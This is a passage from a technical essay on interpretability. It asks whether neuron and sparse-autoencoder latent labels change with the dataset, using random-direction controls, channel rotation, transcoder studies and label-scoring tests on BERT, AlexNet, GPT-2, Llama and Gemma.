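For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is the neuron, so v = (1, 0), and it has no meaning. The second is high for sentences about music and low for sentences about war. The mean hidden state is (0, 3) among questions and (0, −3) among encyclopaedia sentences. Both numbers have a variance of 1 in each dataset, but their covariance happens to be 0.8 among the questions and −0.8 among the encyclopaedia sentences.

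In a Gaussian dataset as large as the Quora questions, the top ten examples would be about four standard deviations above the mean, so t = 4. The top examples centre on (0, 3) + 4 × (1, 0.8) = (4, 6.2) for the questions and on (0, −3) + 4 × (1, −0.8) = (4, −6.2) for the encyclopaedia. In the sketch below, q and e are ordinary questions and encyclopaedia sentences, and Q and E are the top examples of each.

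```
second number (music at the top, war at the bottom)
  7 |                            Q
  6 |                            Q Q
  5 |                  q q
  4 |              q q q
  3 |          q q q
  2 |      q q q
  1 |    q q
  0 |
 -1 |    e e
 -2 |      e e e
 -3 |          e e e
 -4 |              e e e
 -5 |                  e e
 -6 |                            E E
 -7 |                            E
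        -2      0       2       4    first number (the neuron)
```

A labeller would write "music" for the questions and "war" for the encyclopaedia. Both lists of top examples would look convincing, because the examples are more extreme and more alike than ordinary sentences. The standard deviation of their second number is 0.6, compared with 1 for the whole dataset. A second sample from either dataset would give the same label as the first.

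With 768 coordinates, the effect depends on how unevenly the dataset's variance is spread across them. Suppose one theme, such as whether a question is about music, accounts for a share p of the total variance. The squared correlation between a typical random direction and that theme is about p, so top examples four standard deviations out along the direction are about 4√p standard deviations out along the theme. If p is 25%, that is two standard deviations, which only about 2% of sentences reach. If the variance were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the top examples would be only about 0.14 standard deviations out along the theme, and they would have no visible theme.

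Real hidden states form clusters and include outliers, unlike a Gaussian. Both can make top examples even more alike, since the far end of a direction may fall within a single cluster. The formula also applies to meaningful directions. In an MLP like GPT-2's, a neuron's strongest activations follow the order of w·h, where w is the neuron's list of input weights, so a meaningful neuron's top examples also depend on m and S. A coherent list of top examples is therefore not evidence of whether a neuron is meaningful or arbitrary.

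### Random directions that look like neurons

If coherent lists come so easily, randomly chosen directions should get labels about as readily as neurons do. A random-direction control tests this by comparing the two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran this control in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. They described one neuron in the digit network as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. They concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions for finding meaning. But they judged the images by eye and showed only a handful of examples.

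Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a more careful control on BERT. They showed their annotators the top ten sentences for random directions under the same blind conditions they used for neurons. This table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Corpus | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| QNLI | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 |
| Wikipedia | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Novels | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
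| All four | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) |

The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. At least one annotator found a pattern for every random direction and for all but three neurons. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. But if BERT's coordinates were much more meaningful than other directions, this test should have shown some sign of it.

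The study reports the average number of distinct patterns across corpora (2.5) only for neurons. Without the same figure for random directions, we can't tell whether a neuron's label changes as often as a random direction's would.

#### The locality score

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested where the patterns come from. They suspected that top examples look alike because they are close neighbours in BERT's hidden space, where similar sentences sit together. For each top example, they measured its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus and to the other top examples. They then made a histogram of each set of similarities and computed

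L = Σ min(h₁, h₂) / Σ max(h₁, h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two histograms in each bin. This locality score is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the rest, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004).

They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local similarity, but the scores only weakly support this. Even a score of 0.026 is close to no overlap, though scores from small histograms depend heavily on bin width. The difference is also unsurprising, because people are more likely to see a pattern in sentences that resemble one another. It was clear within Quora and within the novels, but not within either set of Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that a high score can't by itself distinguish a local cluster from a concept with its own direction.

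#### Words that follow many neurons

The word trends that hold in all four corpora may be better evidence that BERT's coordinates are arbitrary. They suggest that BERT has consistent directions for some features, but those directions needn't line up with its neurons. If BERT had a direction for quotations, it would overlap slightly with nearly every other direction, so quotation marks would become a little more or less common along many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this pattern. The quotation mark, for example, had a steady trend on about a sixth of the neurons. If BERT kept such features on separate coordinates, each word should show a trend on far fewer neurons.

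### Rotating an image network

The strongest early evidence against arbitrary neurons comes from a convolutional network. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated channels should match about as many concepts as the originals if interpretable concepts lie in most directions, but fewer if training lines concepts up with the channels.

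The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one channel with a score above 0.04 fell by 80% after the rotation. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger ones reduced it more. The rotated layer contains the same information, since the next layer could reverse the rotation.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of matched concepts fell in both, and more so in the scene network, which had more to begin with. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network on the rotated channels. Its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. The network could therefore classify scenes nearly as well from rotated channels, even though those channels were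 much harder to label.

The count uses a fixed threshold, so it may exaggerate the difference. If many channels scored just above 0.04, a modest drop in scores would remove most of their labels. Some rotated channels also still passed the threshold, so a label from this method doesn't prove that a particular channel is special.

The result seems to contradict Szegedy and colleagues, who also used AlexNet and saw no difference between neurons and random directions. The findings probably differ because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top examples, while Network Dissection measures how well a channel matches a concept across the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated channel looked very consistent, but its score over the whole dataset was lower than the original channel's.

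Networks of the same design may also differ in how arbitrary their channels are, depending on how they were trained. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer matched concepts when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations. They suspect that this step lets the network rotate its channels more easily during training.

### MLP neurons as units of computation

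For language models, the best evidence concerns what neurons do, and it doesn't depend on labels. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "has" and "have" after a phrase like "The secretaries near the cars". They kept a small set of units working normally, replaced every other unit's activation with its average, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. If m is that preference, the score for a set C is

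(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced. A score of 1 means that the set accounts for the whole preference.

If each unit were an arbitrary direction, information about singular and plural would be spread thinly over a huge number of units. Arora and colleagues found roughly this for the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no elementwise function after it. The set of MLP neurons needed was about 100 times smaller, even though each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. They also found a gap of about 100 times in the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, and a large gap in the other. Arora and colleagues suggest that the elementwise function causes the gap.

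This comparison is less clean than the one on AlexNet because the MLP's output isn't simply a rotated copy of its neurons. Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron, Llama's neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose label is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They gave the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the neuron's activation. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to have such a large and specific effect, though they didn't try random combinations of neurons for comparison.

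#### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found many transcoder latents that closely copy single neurons, although ordinary transcoder training includes no information about the neurons' directions. They counted a latent as a copy if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't happen by chance.

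Two thirds of the way through the models tested, copies of neurons accounted for between 38% and 83% of latent activations, and for more than half in most transcoders. Copies were a much smaller share of the latents themselves, but the average copy was active over ten times as often as other latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of the neurons had a matching latent in a transcoder with about 260,000 latents, judged by the direction they write to.

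Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on that layer, with different random starting weights for each member of a pair. A latent that reflects something real in the network should appear in both transcoders. These percentages are calculated from their counts.

| Latents in the transcoder | Neuron copies that recur | Other latents that recur | Copies as a share of all recurring latents |
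|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 94% | 6% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 48% |

Copies of single neurons nearly always recur, and other latents rarely do. However, many of the other latents in these transcoders had barely moved from their random starting weights, so they may have failed to recur because of the training method. With a different kind of transcoder, called JumpReLU, about 67,000 of some 260,000 latents recurred, and only about a fifth of those were copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what the rest are.

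They also compared how each transcoder's output and the real MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. In layer 22, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the latents that copy 28 neurons involved in addition reduced accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

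All this makes it very unlikely that these neurons are arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that each has a single meaning. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so copying the neurons is a good way for a program to imitate the MLP, whether or not they make sense to people. The program could copy a polysemantic neuron just as accurately, and the neurons in Gemma do look polysemantic at their weaker activations.

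### Which neurons could be arbitrary?

A good explanation for the changing labels of BERT's hidden-state coordinates is that the coordinates are arbitrary directions. BERT's design gives most of them no special role, random directions are just as easy to label, and the words associated with one coordinate tend to be associated with many others. Neuron 221 could be labeled "song titles" on Quora and "historical events" on Wikipedia without representing either, or anything they share. The outlier coordinates may be an exception.

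An arbitrary direction is a much weaker explanation for convolutional channels. These channels usually come after an elementwise function, and rotating similar channels destroys most of their labels, yet many channels in the scene network still changed labels. Nobody appears to have rotated that network, and it is a ResNet, a design that normally includes batch normalisation. But Zhou and colleagues found more distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer of ResNets than in that of any other design they compared, which would be surprising if ResNet channels were arbitrary directions.

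For MLP neurons in the middle and late layers of current language models, an arbitrary direction is the least likely of the three explanations. If their labels change with the dataset, the cause is more likely to be several unrelated features, one broad feature, or poor labelling.

The evidence is less clear for early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of latent activations that come from neuron copies is near zero in the first layers and passes 50% only around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, so transcoders benefit less from copying them. That is more plausible than early neurons being arbitrary, because the elementwise function is the same in every layer. Training may also explain part of the shortage. When they initialized a transcoder for layer 22 with the neurons' own directions instead of random ones, the share of latents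 that at least loosely matched the direction a neuron reads from rose from 11% to 92%, while the transcoder's performance changed little. A transcoder can therefore miss neurons that it could have used, so a lack of copies in an early layer doesn't show that the neurons there are arbitrary.

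## How can one tell which explanation holds for a given neuron?

The three explanations shade into one another. A neuron can mix two broad features, such as pets and vehicles, and an arbitrary direction also mixes features, only many more of them. If we knew the weight wᵢ of every feature in a neuron's activation, we could calculate an effective number of features:

N = (Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴.

N is 1 for a neuron with one feature. For the invented neuron with weights of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, it is about 2.6. For a random direction in a space with 768 perpendicular features, it is about 256.

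Nobody has such a list of weights for a real neuron, and the count also depends on how finely one divides the features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one feature if mammals count as a single feature and two if each species counts separately. But an experiment can show whether the unit also responds to horses, as a mammal neuron should.

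The table shows what each explanation predicts under five tests.

| Test | Several unrelated features | One broad feature | Arbitrary direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare inputs from different datasets at the same activation | They fall into a few separate themes | They share a general property to a similar degree | They share little |
| Keep the supposed shared property and change the topic | Activation drops | Activation stays high | Activation usually drops |
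| Write inputs between two labels | Activation drops if neither feature is present and adds up if both are | Activation stays high | Activation usually drops |
| Label random directions too | The neuron's labels fit better than theirs | One general label fits better than theirs in every dataset | The neuron's labels fit no better than theirs |
| Change the neuron's activation | The effect on the output differs between contexts | The effect is of the same kind in every context | The effect resembles that of a random direction |

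No single test distinguishes all three explanations. Testing the neuron on new inputs is the best way to identify a broad feature, and comparing it with random directions is the best way to identify an arbitrary direction.

### Checking the labels first

The tests start from the neuron's labels, so it helps to know how good those labels are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of GPT-4's labels for MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, the researchers had a language model write sentences that fitted it and collected text that activated the neuron.

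On average, only 64% of the sentences that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The check was strict because it counted any activation above zero, but these were supposed to be the best labels.

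The original scores didn't reveal these errors because they were based on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label. They took concepts that matched a neuron well and altered them in two ways, each of which should lower the score. They removed the concept from half the inputs that had it, to imitate a label that is too narrow, and added it to random inputs until twice as many had it, to imitate one that is too broad. The table shows how often the score fell for five of the measures.

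| Measure | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, on top and random examples only | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 measures, including IoU and correlation on all inputs, passed both tests. OpenAI's score is of the third kind, which often fails to detect that a label is too broad.

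Even a good measure doesn't show why a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to "dogs or bridges", so the label "dogs" is too narrow. The label would also be too narrow for a neuron that responds to all pets, and the score would fall in the same way.

### Comparing activations on one scale

A list of top examples shows the order of the activations but not their size. Size matters in BERT, where Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped only 38% of the time.

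Chance can't explain why the ranges fail to overlap in 62% of cases. If two corpora of equal size were random samples of the same text, the ranges would fail to overlap only if the ten strongest sentences overall all came from one corpus, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2%. For the most unequal pair of corpora, with about 59,000 and 204,000 sentences, the probability is about 8%.

However, all three explanations allow for such differences. The invented neuron and its twin both peaked at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 in the three corpora, and an arbitrary direction's highest activations depend on each corpus's average and spread. Comparing inputs with equal activations is more informative. If a neuron's top Wikipedia sentences have activations of about 0.9, one can compare them with Quora questions that also reach 0.9, even if hundreds of other questions score higher. If the neuron represents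 one broad feature, that feature should be about equally strong in both groups.

A gradual change in meaning as the activation falls can also suggest one broad feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations include similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. One feature with central and marginal examples would behave this way, although the paper notes that interference between overlapping features could also cause imprecise activations.

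*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of hidden-state coordinates on one scale. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations for each news topic formed roughly a bell curve with its own centre. For one coordinate, articles near the centre of the technology curve were about microchips. Those near its upper edge mixed technology with business, and those near its lower edge mixed technology with sport or world news.

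Haider and colleagues interpret this as polysemanticity, but an arbitrary direction could produce the same pattern. If articles on each topic form a cluster in the hidden space, each cluster will have its own average and spread along any direction. Repeating the analysis on random directions would show whether neurons differ from them.

### Writing new inputs

The simplest new inputs to test are texts similar to the top examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent and asked it for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a label, so a badly worded label can't affect the result.

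Of 1,347 latents that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain this, because people rated 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating examples. So a latent's top examples can share an obvious theme that isn't enough to activate it.

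Tian and colleagues suggest trying the method on neurons, which could help identify arbitrary directions. Suppose the dataset is Gaussian and a theme's squared correlation with such a neuron is p. Top examples that are t standard deviations above the mean along the neuron are then, on average, t√p above it along the theme. New sentences that match the top examples on the theme, but have nothing else in common with them, are on average only t√p × √p = tp above the mean along the neuron. If t is 4 and p is 25%, the average activation falls from four standard deviations above the mean to one, a level that about 16% of ordinary sentences exceed. The drop would be smaller if the new sentences also copied properties that a reader doesn't notice, such as sentence length. New court citations, by contrast, would activate the invented neuron as strongly as the old ones did.

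#### Keeping the property and changing the topic

To test for a broad feature, a researcher needs a guess about what the labels share. If the guess is "formulaic writing", they could show the neuron a knitting pattern, which is formulaic but not about law, baking or trains. They could also rewrite the court citations as casual conversation, which keeps the topic but removes the formulaic style. A neuron for formulaic writing should respond to the knitting pattern but not to the conversation.

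The closest published experiment, in Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, is on latents. It used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing content and that responded to both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. Depending on the layer, these latents did not respond to 7% to 15% of English paraphrases and 21% to 30% of Serbian versions. In the deepest layer tested, they did not respond to 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

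A neuron may represent a broad feature even if it misses some inputs that have the relevant property. For example, it may miss text written in a different alphabet, even though the meaning is the same. Karne suggests that the network may be worse at recognising the property in a form that was rare in its training data. It is therefore best to test several topics, and to test paraphrases of the original examples to see how many misses to expect even when the topic stays the same.

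#### Inputs between two labels

A sentence that fits two of the labels can distinguish the invented neuron from its twin. If a sentence contained both a court citation and a baking instruction at full strength, the neuron with unrelated features would reach 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9, well above its top examples in any of the three corpora, while the twin would stay at about 1.0. In a real network, each feature might be weaker in a mixed sentence, so the increase could be smaller.

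Another test is to measure the neuron's activation on sentences that fall between the labels without fitting either. The activation should stay high if the neuron represents one broad feature. It should drop if the neuron represents unrelated features, and probably also if it is an arbitrary direction. In the earlier example of a direction that got the labels "music" and "war", sentences halfway between the two have an average activation of −2.4, compared with 4 for the top examples. A drop is therefore evidence against a broad feature, but it doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

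### Labelling random directions

Random directions in BERT had coherent top examples as often as neurons did, so coherence can't show that a particular neuron is special. A better test is to label the neuron and perhaps 100 random directions from the same layer, then score every label with a measure such as correlation, both over all the inputs and on a dataset that the labeller didn't see. If the neuron has a broad feature and the labeller has identified it, the neuron's label should score higher than nearly all the others on both datasets.

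If a neuron chosen in advance beats 95 of 100 random directions, that is good evidence that it isn't just an arbitrary direction. The same result is weak evidence if the neuron was picked after seeing the scores, since about 38 of BERT's 768 coordinates would do that well by luck. The test also can't distinguish a neuron that responds to unrelated features from one that responds to a single broad feature, because both should beat random directions.

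### Changing the activation

Barez and colleagues consider a neuron easy to interpret if its activation is high for one concept and near zero otherwise, and if changing the activation moves the model's output towards or away from that concept.

To apply the third condition here, a researcher would change the neuron's activation by the same amount in one context for each label and in text that fits none of the labels. An MLP neuron adds the same direction to the hidden state whatever the text is about. Any difference in effect between contexts must therefore come from how the rest of the network uses that addition, so the researcher has to measure the model's predictions.

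Huang and colleagues tested whether labels identify neurons that affect the model's output. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They replaced some neurons' activations with the values from "The year after 2000 is" to see whether the answer became "2001". They ran similar tasks for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. Except for numbers, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the weak results were at least partly due to the labels.

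They found no task in which changing a single neuron's activation changed the answer. A neuron that has no effect alone isn't necessarily an arbitrary direction, because other neurons may carry the same information. Arora and colleagues did change Llama's answers about state capitals through a single neuron, but they scaled its activation instead of swapping in a value from another sentence.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares effects between contexts, as this test requires, but for groups of neurons rather than single neurons. It tests GPT-2 on 53 words with two meanings and measures perplexity, which rises when the model's predictions of text get worse.

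| Neurons switched off (142 per group) | Change for the first meaning | Change for the second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons selective for the second meaning clearly matter more for that meaning. The result for the first group is less convincing, because switching off random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount, though in the opposite direction.

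Haider and colleagues switched off coordinates only when their activations fell within the range typical of one topic. They used a GPT-2 model trained to sort encyclopaedia articles into 14 categories. Setting half of the coordinates to zero on every input lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points for the target category and 15 for the others. Setting coordinates to zero only within the target's ranges lowered it by 78 and 1.5 points. This result does not necessarily show that each coordinate does a different job in each range. The method leaves an activation unchanged if it falls outside the target's range, so it would probably do little harm to the other categories even if the coordinates were arbitrary directions.

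### Neuron 221

The published data make "song titles" an unlikely meaning for neuron 221. The QNLI passages come from Wikipedia, which has many sentences about songs, yet the top examples from those passages are about dated events. A narrower label, "questions about what a song means", is harder to rule out. Such questions are common on Quora and rare in encyclopaedias and novels, so the top examples from the other corpora might activate the neuron only weakly.

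Comparing the activations on one scale would test this, but Bolukbasi and colleagues report the 38% overlap for all neurons together and don't give neuron 221's values. If its top Wikipedia sentences activated it much less than hundreds of Quora questions about other subjects did, the "historical events" label would describe the neuron poorly. If they activated it as strongly as the song questions did, the narrower label would be wrong.

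The other missing measurement is the neuron's activation on sentences written to test an explanation. All nine published top examples contain a name, so names are an obvious property to test. In the example "Lara pulled out the document Reed had supplied from Gresham's briefcase," from the novels, a researcher could replace "Lara", "Reed" and "Gresham's" with "she", "he" and "the". The researcher could also remove the names from the song questions and the dated events, then add names to sentences on other topics. If the neuron has a broad feature related to names, its activation should fall when names are removed and rise when they are added, whatever the topic. Measuring the same edits along random directions would show how much change to expect from any edit of that size.

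A causal test would be less informative, because changing neuron 221 can't affect which words BERT predicts. The neuron belongs to the final hidden state of the marker that opens the input, and the original BERT uses that hidden state only to predict whether one passage follows another.

Until someone makes these measurements, the best guess is that the neuron is an arbitrary direction, but only because that is the best guess for most of BERT's hidden-state coordinates.

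### The "pool table" and "horse" channel

More of the evidence is already public for channel 239 of the scene network, which is labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled out polysemanticity because each label scored so low on the other dataset.

But the channel's score of 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k is higher than chance would produce. A channel that was active at a random 0.5% of picture locations would have an expected score below 0.005 for any concept, however common. The other channels labelled "horse" on Pascal also had low scores on ADE20k:

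| Channel | "Horse" on Pascal | "Horse" on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | 0.187 | 0.016 |
| 239 | 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 185 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| 483 | 0.041 | 0.006 |

The likely reason is that ADE20k has few horses. If horses cover 0.01% of its picture area, a score of 0.011 means that channel 239 is active on about 55% of the horse area. If they cover 0.1%, it is active on about 6.5% of the horse area. Either would be far more than the 0.5% expected by chance. The score of 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal is similarly uninformative, because even channel 446, which scored 0.193 for "pool table" on ADE20k, scored only 0.006 on Pascal.

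So channel 239 probably responds to both pool tables and horses, or to things that appear with them, within the same dataset. This makes it a better candidate for polysemanticity than Ramaswamy and colleagues thought. But it could instead respond to one broad feature that the two share. Pool tables usually have green cloth and horses often stand on grass, so the feature might be large green surfaces. It might also be legs, since both have them.

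Testing the channel on new pictures could distinguish these possibilities. A channel for green surfaces should respond to an empty lawn but not to a horse on sand or a pool table with blue cloth. A channel for legs should respond to a dining table. If the channel responds to the horse on sand and the blue pool table, but not to the lawn or the dining table, two unrelated features would be the best explanation. An arbitrary direction is less likely, because rotating the channels of similar networks removed most of their labels and the score of 0.171 is over four times the threshold. Measuring how often random directions in this layer score that high for any concept would test this.

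## Does a sparse dictionary remove the dependence on the dataset?

If channel 239 of the scene network responds to both pool tables and horses, no single label will be right for it. The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary. Ideally, it would have one latent for pool tables and another for horses, and each would keep its label on any dataset. In practice, latents isolate some narrow features better than neurons do, but the dataset still affects which latents a dictionary contains and how well their labels remain accurate.

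### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a layer's list of activations h and computes

z = σ(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

The first step, the encoder, computes the latents' activations z, and σ sets most of them to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds h from the latents' directions, the columns of D. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

L = |h − ĥ|² + λS(z),

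where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty for active latents, and λ sets the size of that penalty. In the standard version, σ is the ReLU and S is the sum of the entries of z. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

This could solve the problem of the invented neuron that responds to court citations (f₁) and baking instructions (f₂). Leaving out its third feature, its activation is a = f₁ + 0.9f₂. Suppose another neuron in the layer has the activation a′ = f₂ − f₁. The encoder can then recover both features:

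(a − 0.9a′)/1.9 = f₁ and (a + a′)/1.9 = f₂.

On any corpus, a latent that computes the first expression responds only to citations, and one that computes the second responds only to baking instructions. If there are more features than neurons, the separation can't be exact for every input, but it can still work well when few features are present at once.

However, the autoencoder can only learn this separation from text that contains both features. In court records, f₂ is always zero, so a = f₁. A latent that copies the first neuron would match f₁ exactly there, and training would not favor (a − 0.9a′)/1.9 over it. But on recipes, the copy would respond to baking instructions, as the neuron does, so its label would change with the dataset.

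The training text could also contain both features but always together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate such features. Weaker associations can also mix features. In a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the latents for four features absorbed part of a fifth feature's direction when the fifth was correlated with the other four, but not when it was uncorrelated. Which features occur together depends on the corpus, so the latents' directions can too.

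### Are latents easier to label than neurons?

Automated tests usually favour latents over single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison by Paulo and colleagues in which latents scored as more interpretable. In one common test, a language model reads a label and guesses which texts in a set activate the latent. Half of the texts do, so random guessing would score 0.5. Paulo and Belrose used this test and a similar one on the latents of a small Pythia model in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026). The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

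A latent can get a high score without representing anything the network learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and the latents could still get high scores. The scores are also weak evidence that a label fits other corpora if the test texts come from the same corpus as the examples used to write the label.

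Latents have their clearest advantage over neurons in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with word pairs such as "public health". The top example contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and almost never for neurons. A latent should often get the same label from other corpora that contain the pair, but they took the top examples from a single web corpus and didn't check this.

The result also depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the pair in 2.6% of cases for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one trained in nested parts. But classifiers detected the pairs equally well from either transcoder's latents.

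Shabalin and Piotrowski compared classifiers that used one neuron with classifiers that used one transcoder latent on a broader set of 113 classification tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, neurons had the higher average score in all eight models. They scored 0.856 to the latents' 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.851 to 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B. So a dictionary seems most useful for narrow features that no single neuron isolates.

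### The effect of the training text

Dictionaries trained on different corpora can give very different accounts of the same network. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used The Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had the same settings, including 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens.

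They tested how well each dictionary could represent refusal. Earlier research had found a direction in the hidden state that is closely tied to whether a chat model refuses a request. This direction is the average hidden state at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Computing it doesn't require a dictionary, so it provides an independent standard for judging one.

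The chat dictionary reproduced the direction much more accurately than the Pile dictionary. Even the best combination of 32 Pile latents approximated it no better than a single chat latent.

The latents also had different meanings. The two most important latents in the chat dictionary activated at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile dictionary, one of the top two often activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary had a latent related to harm, but it activated on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than on harmful requests as such. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are too rare in The Pile for one of the 32,768 latents to represent them.

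Variance explained, a standard quality check, would have shown little sign of this. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance in the hidden states, and the Pile dictionary explained 75%.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Kissane and colleagues trained another dictionary on conversations, using the base model, which had not been trained to chat. This dictionary reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than the dictionary trained on the chat model itself with text from the Pile.

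The comparison uses one small model with one dictionary per corpus, so chance may explain some of the difference. A larger dictionary trained on the Pile might also have contained a latent for refusal.

Later work found similar gaps in larger models. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages and tested it on three other kinds of text. For each kind, they then trained a small second autoencoder with 1,024 latents to predict the first one's error, h − ĥ. Adding the two outputs gives a better reconstruction. The table shows the share of variance explained.

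| Text | Original dictionary | With 1,024 extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| Russian web pages | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

The original dictionary explained 0.719 of the variance on general text, and the extra latents hardly changed this. Retraining the whole dictionary on the debates raised the variance explained on the debates even further, to 0.850, but lowered it on general text to 0.515.

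*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts in particular domains. Such additions help only if someone suspects the original dictionary is missing something. A researcher with no reason to test Russian text would not have known about the gap. Explained variance doesn't show whether the added latents have clear meanings or whether their labels still fit other text.

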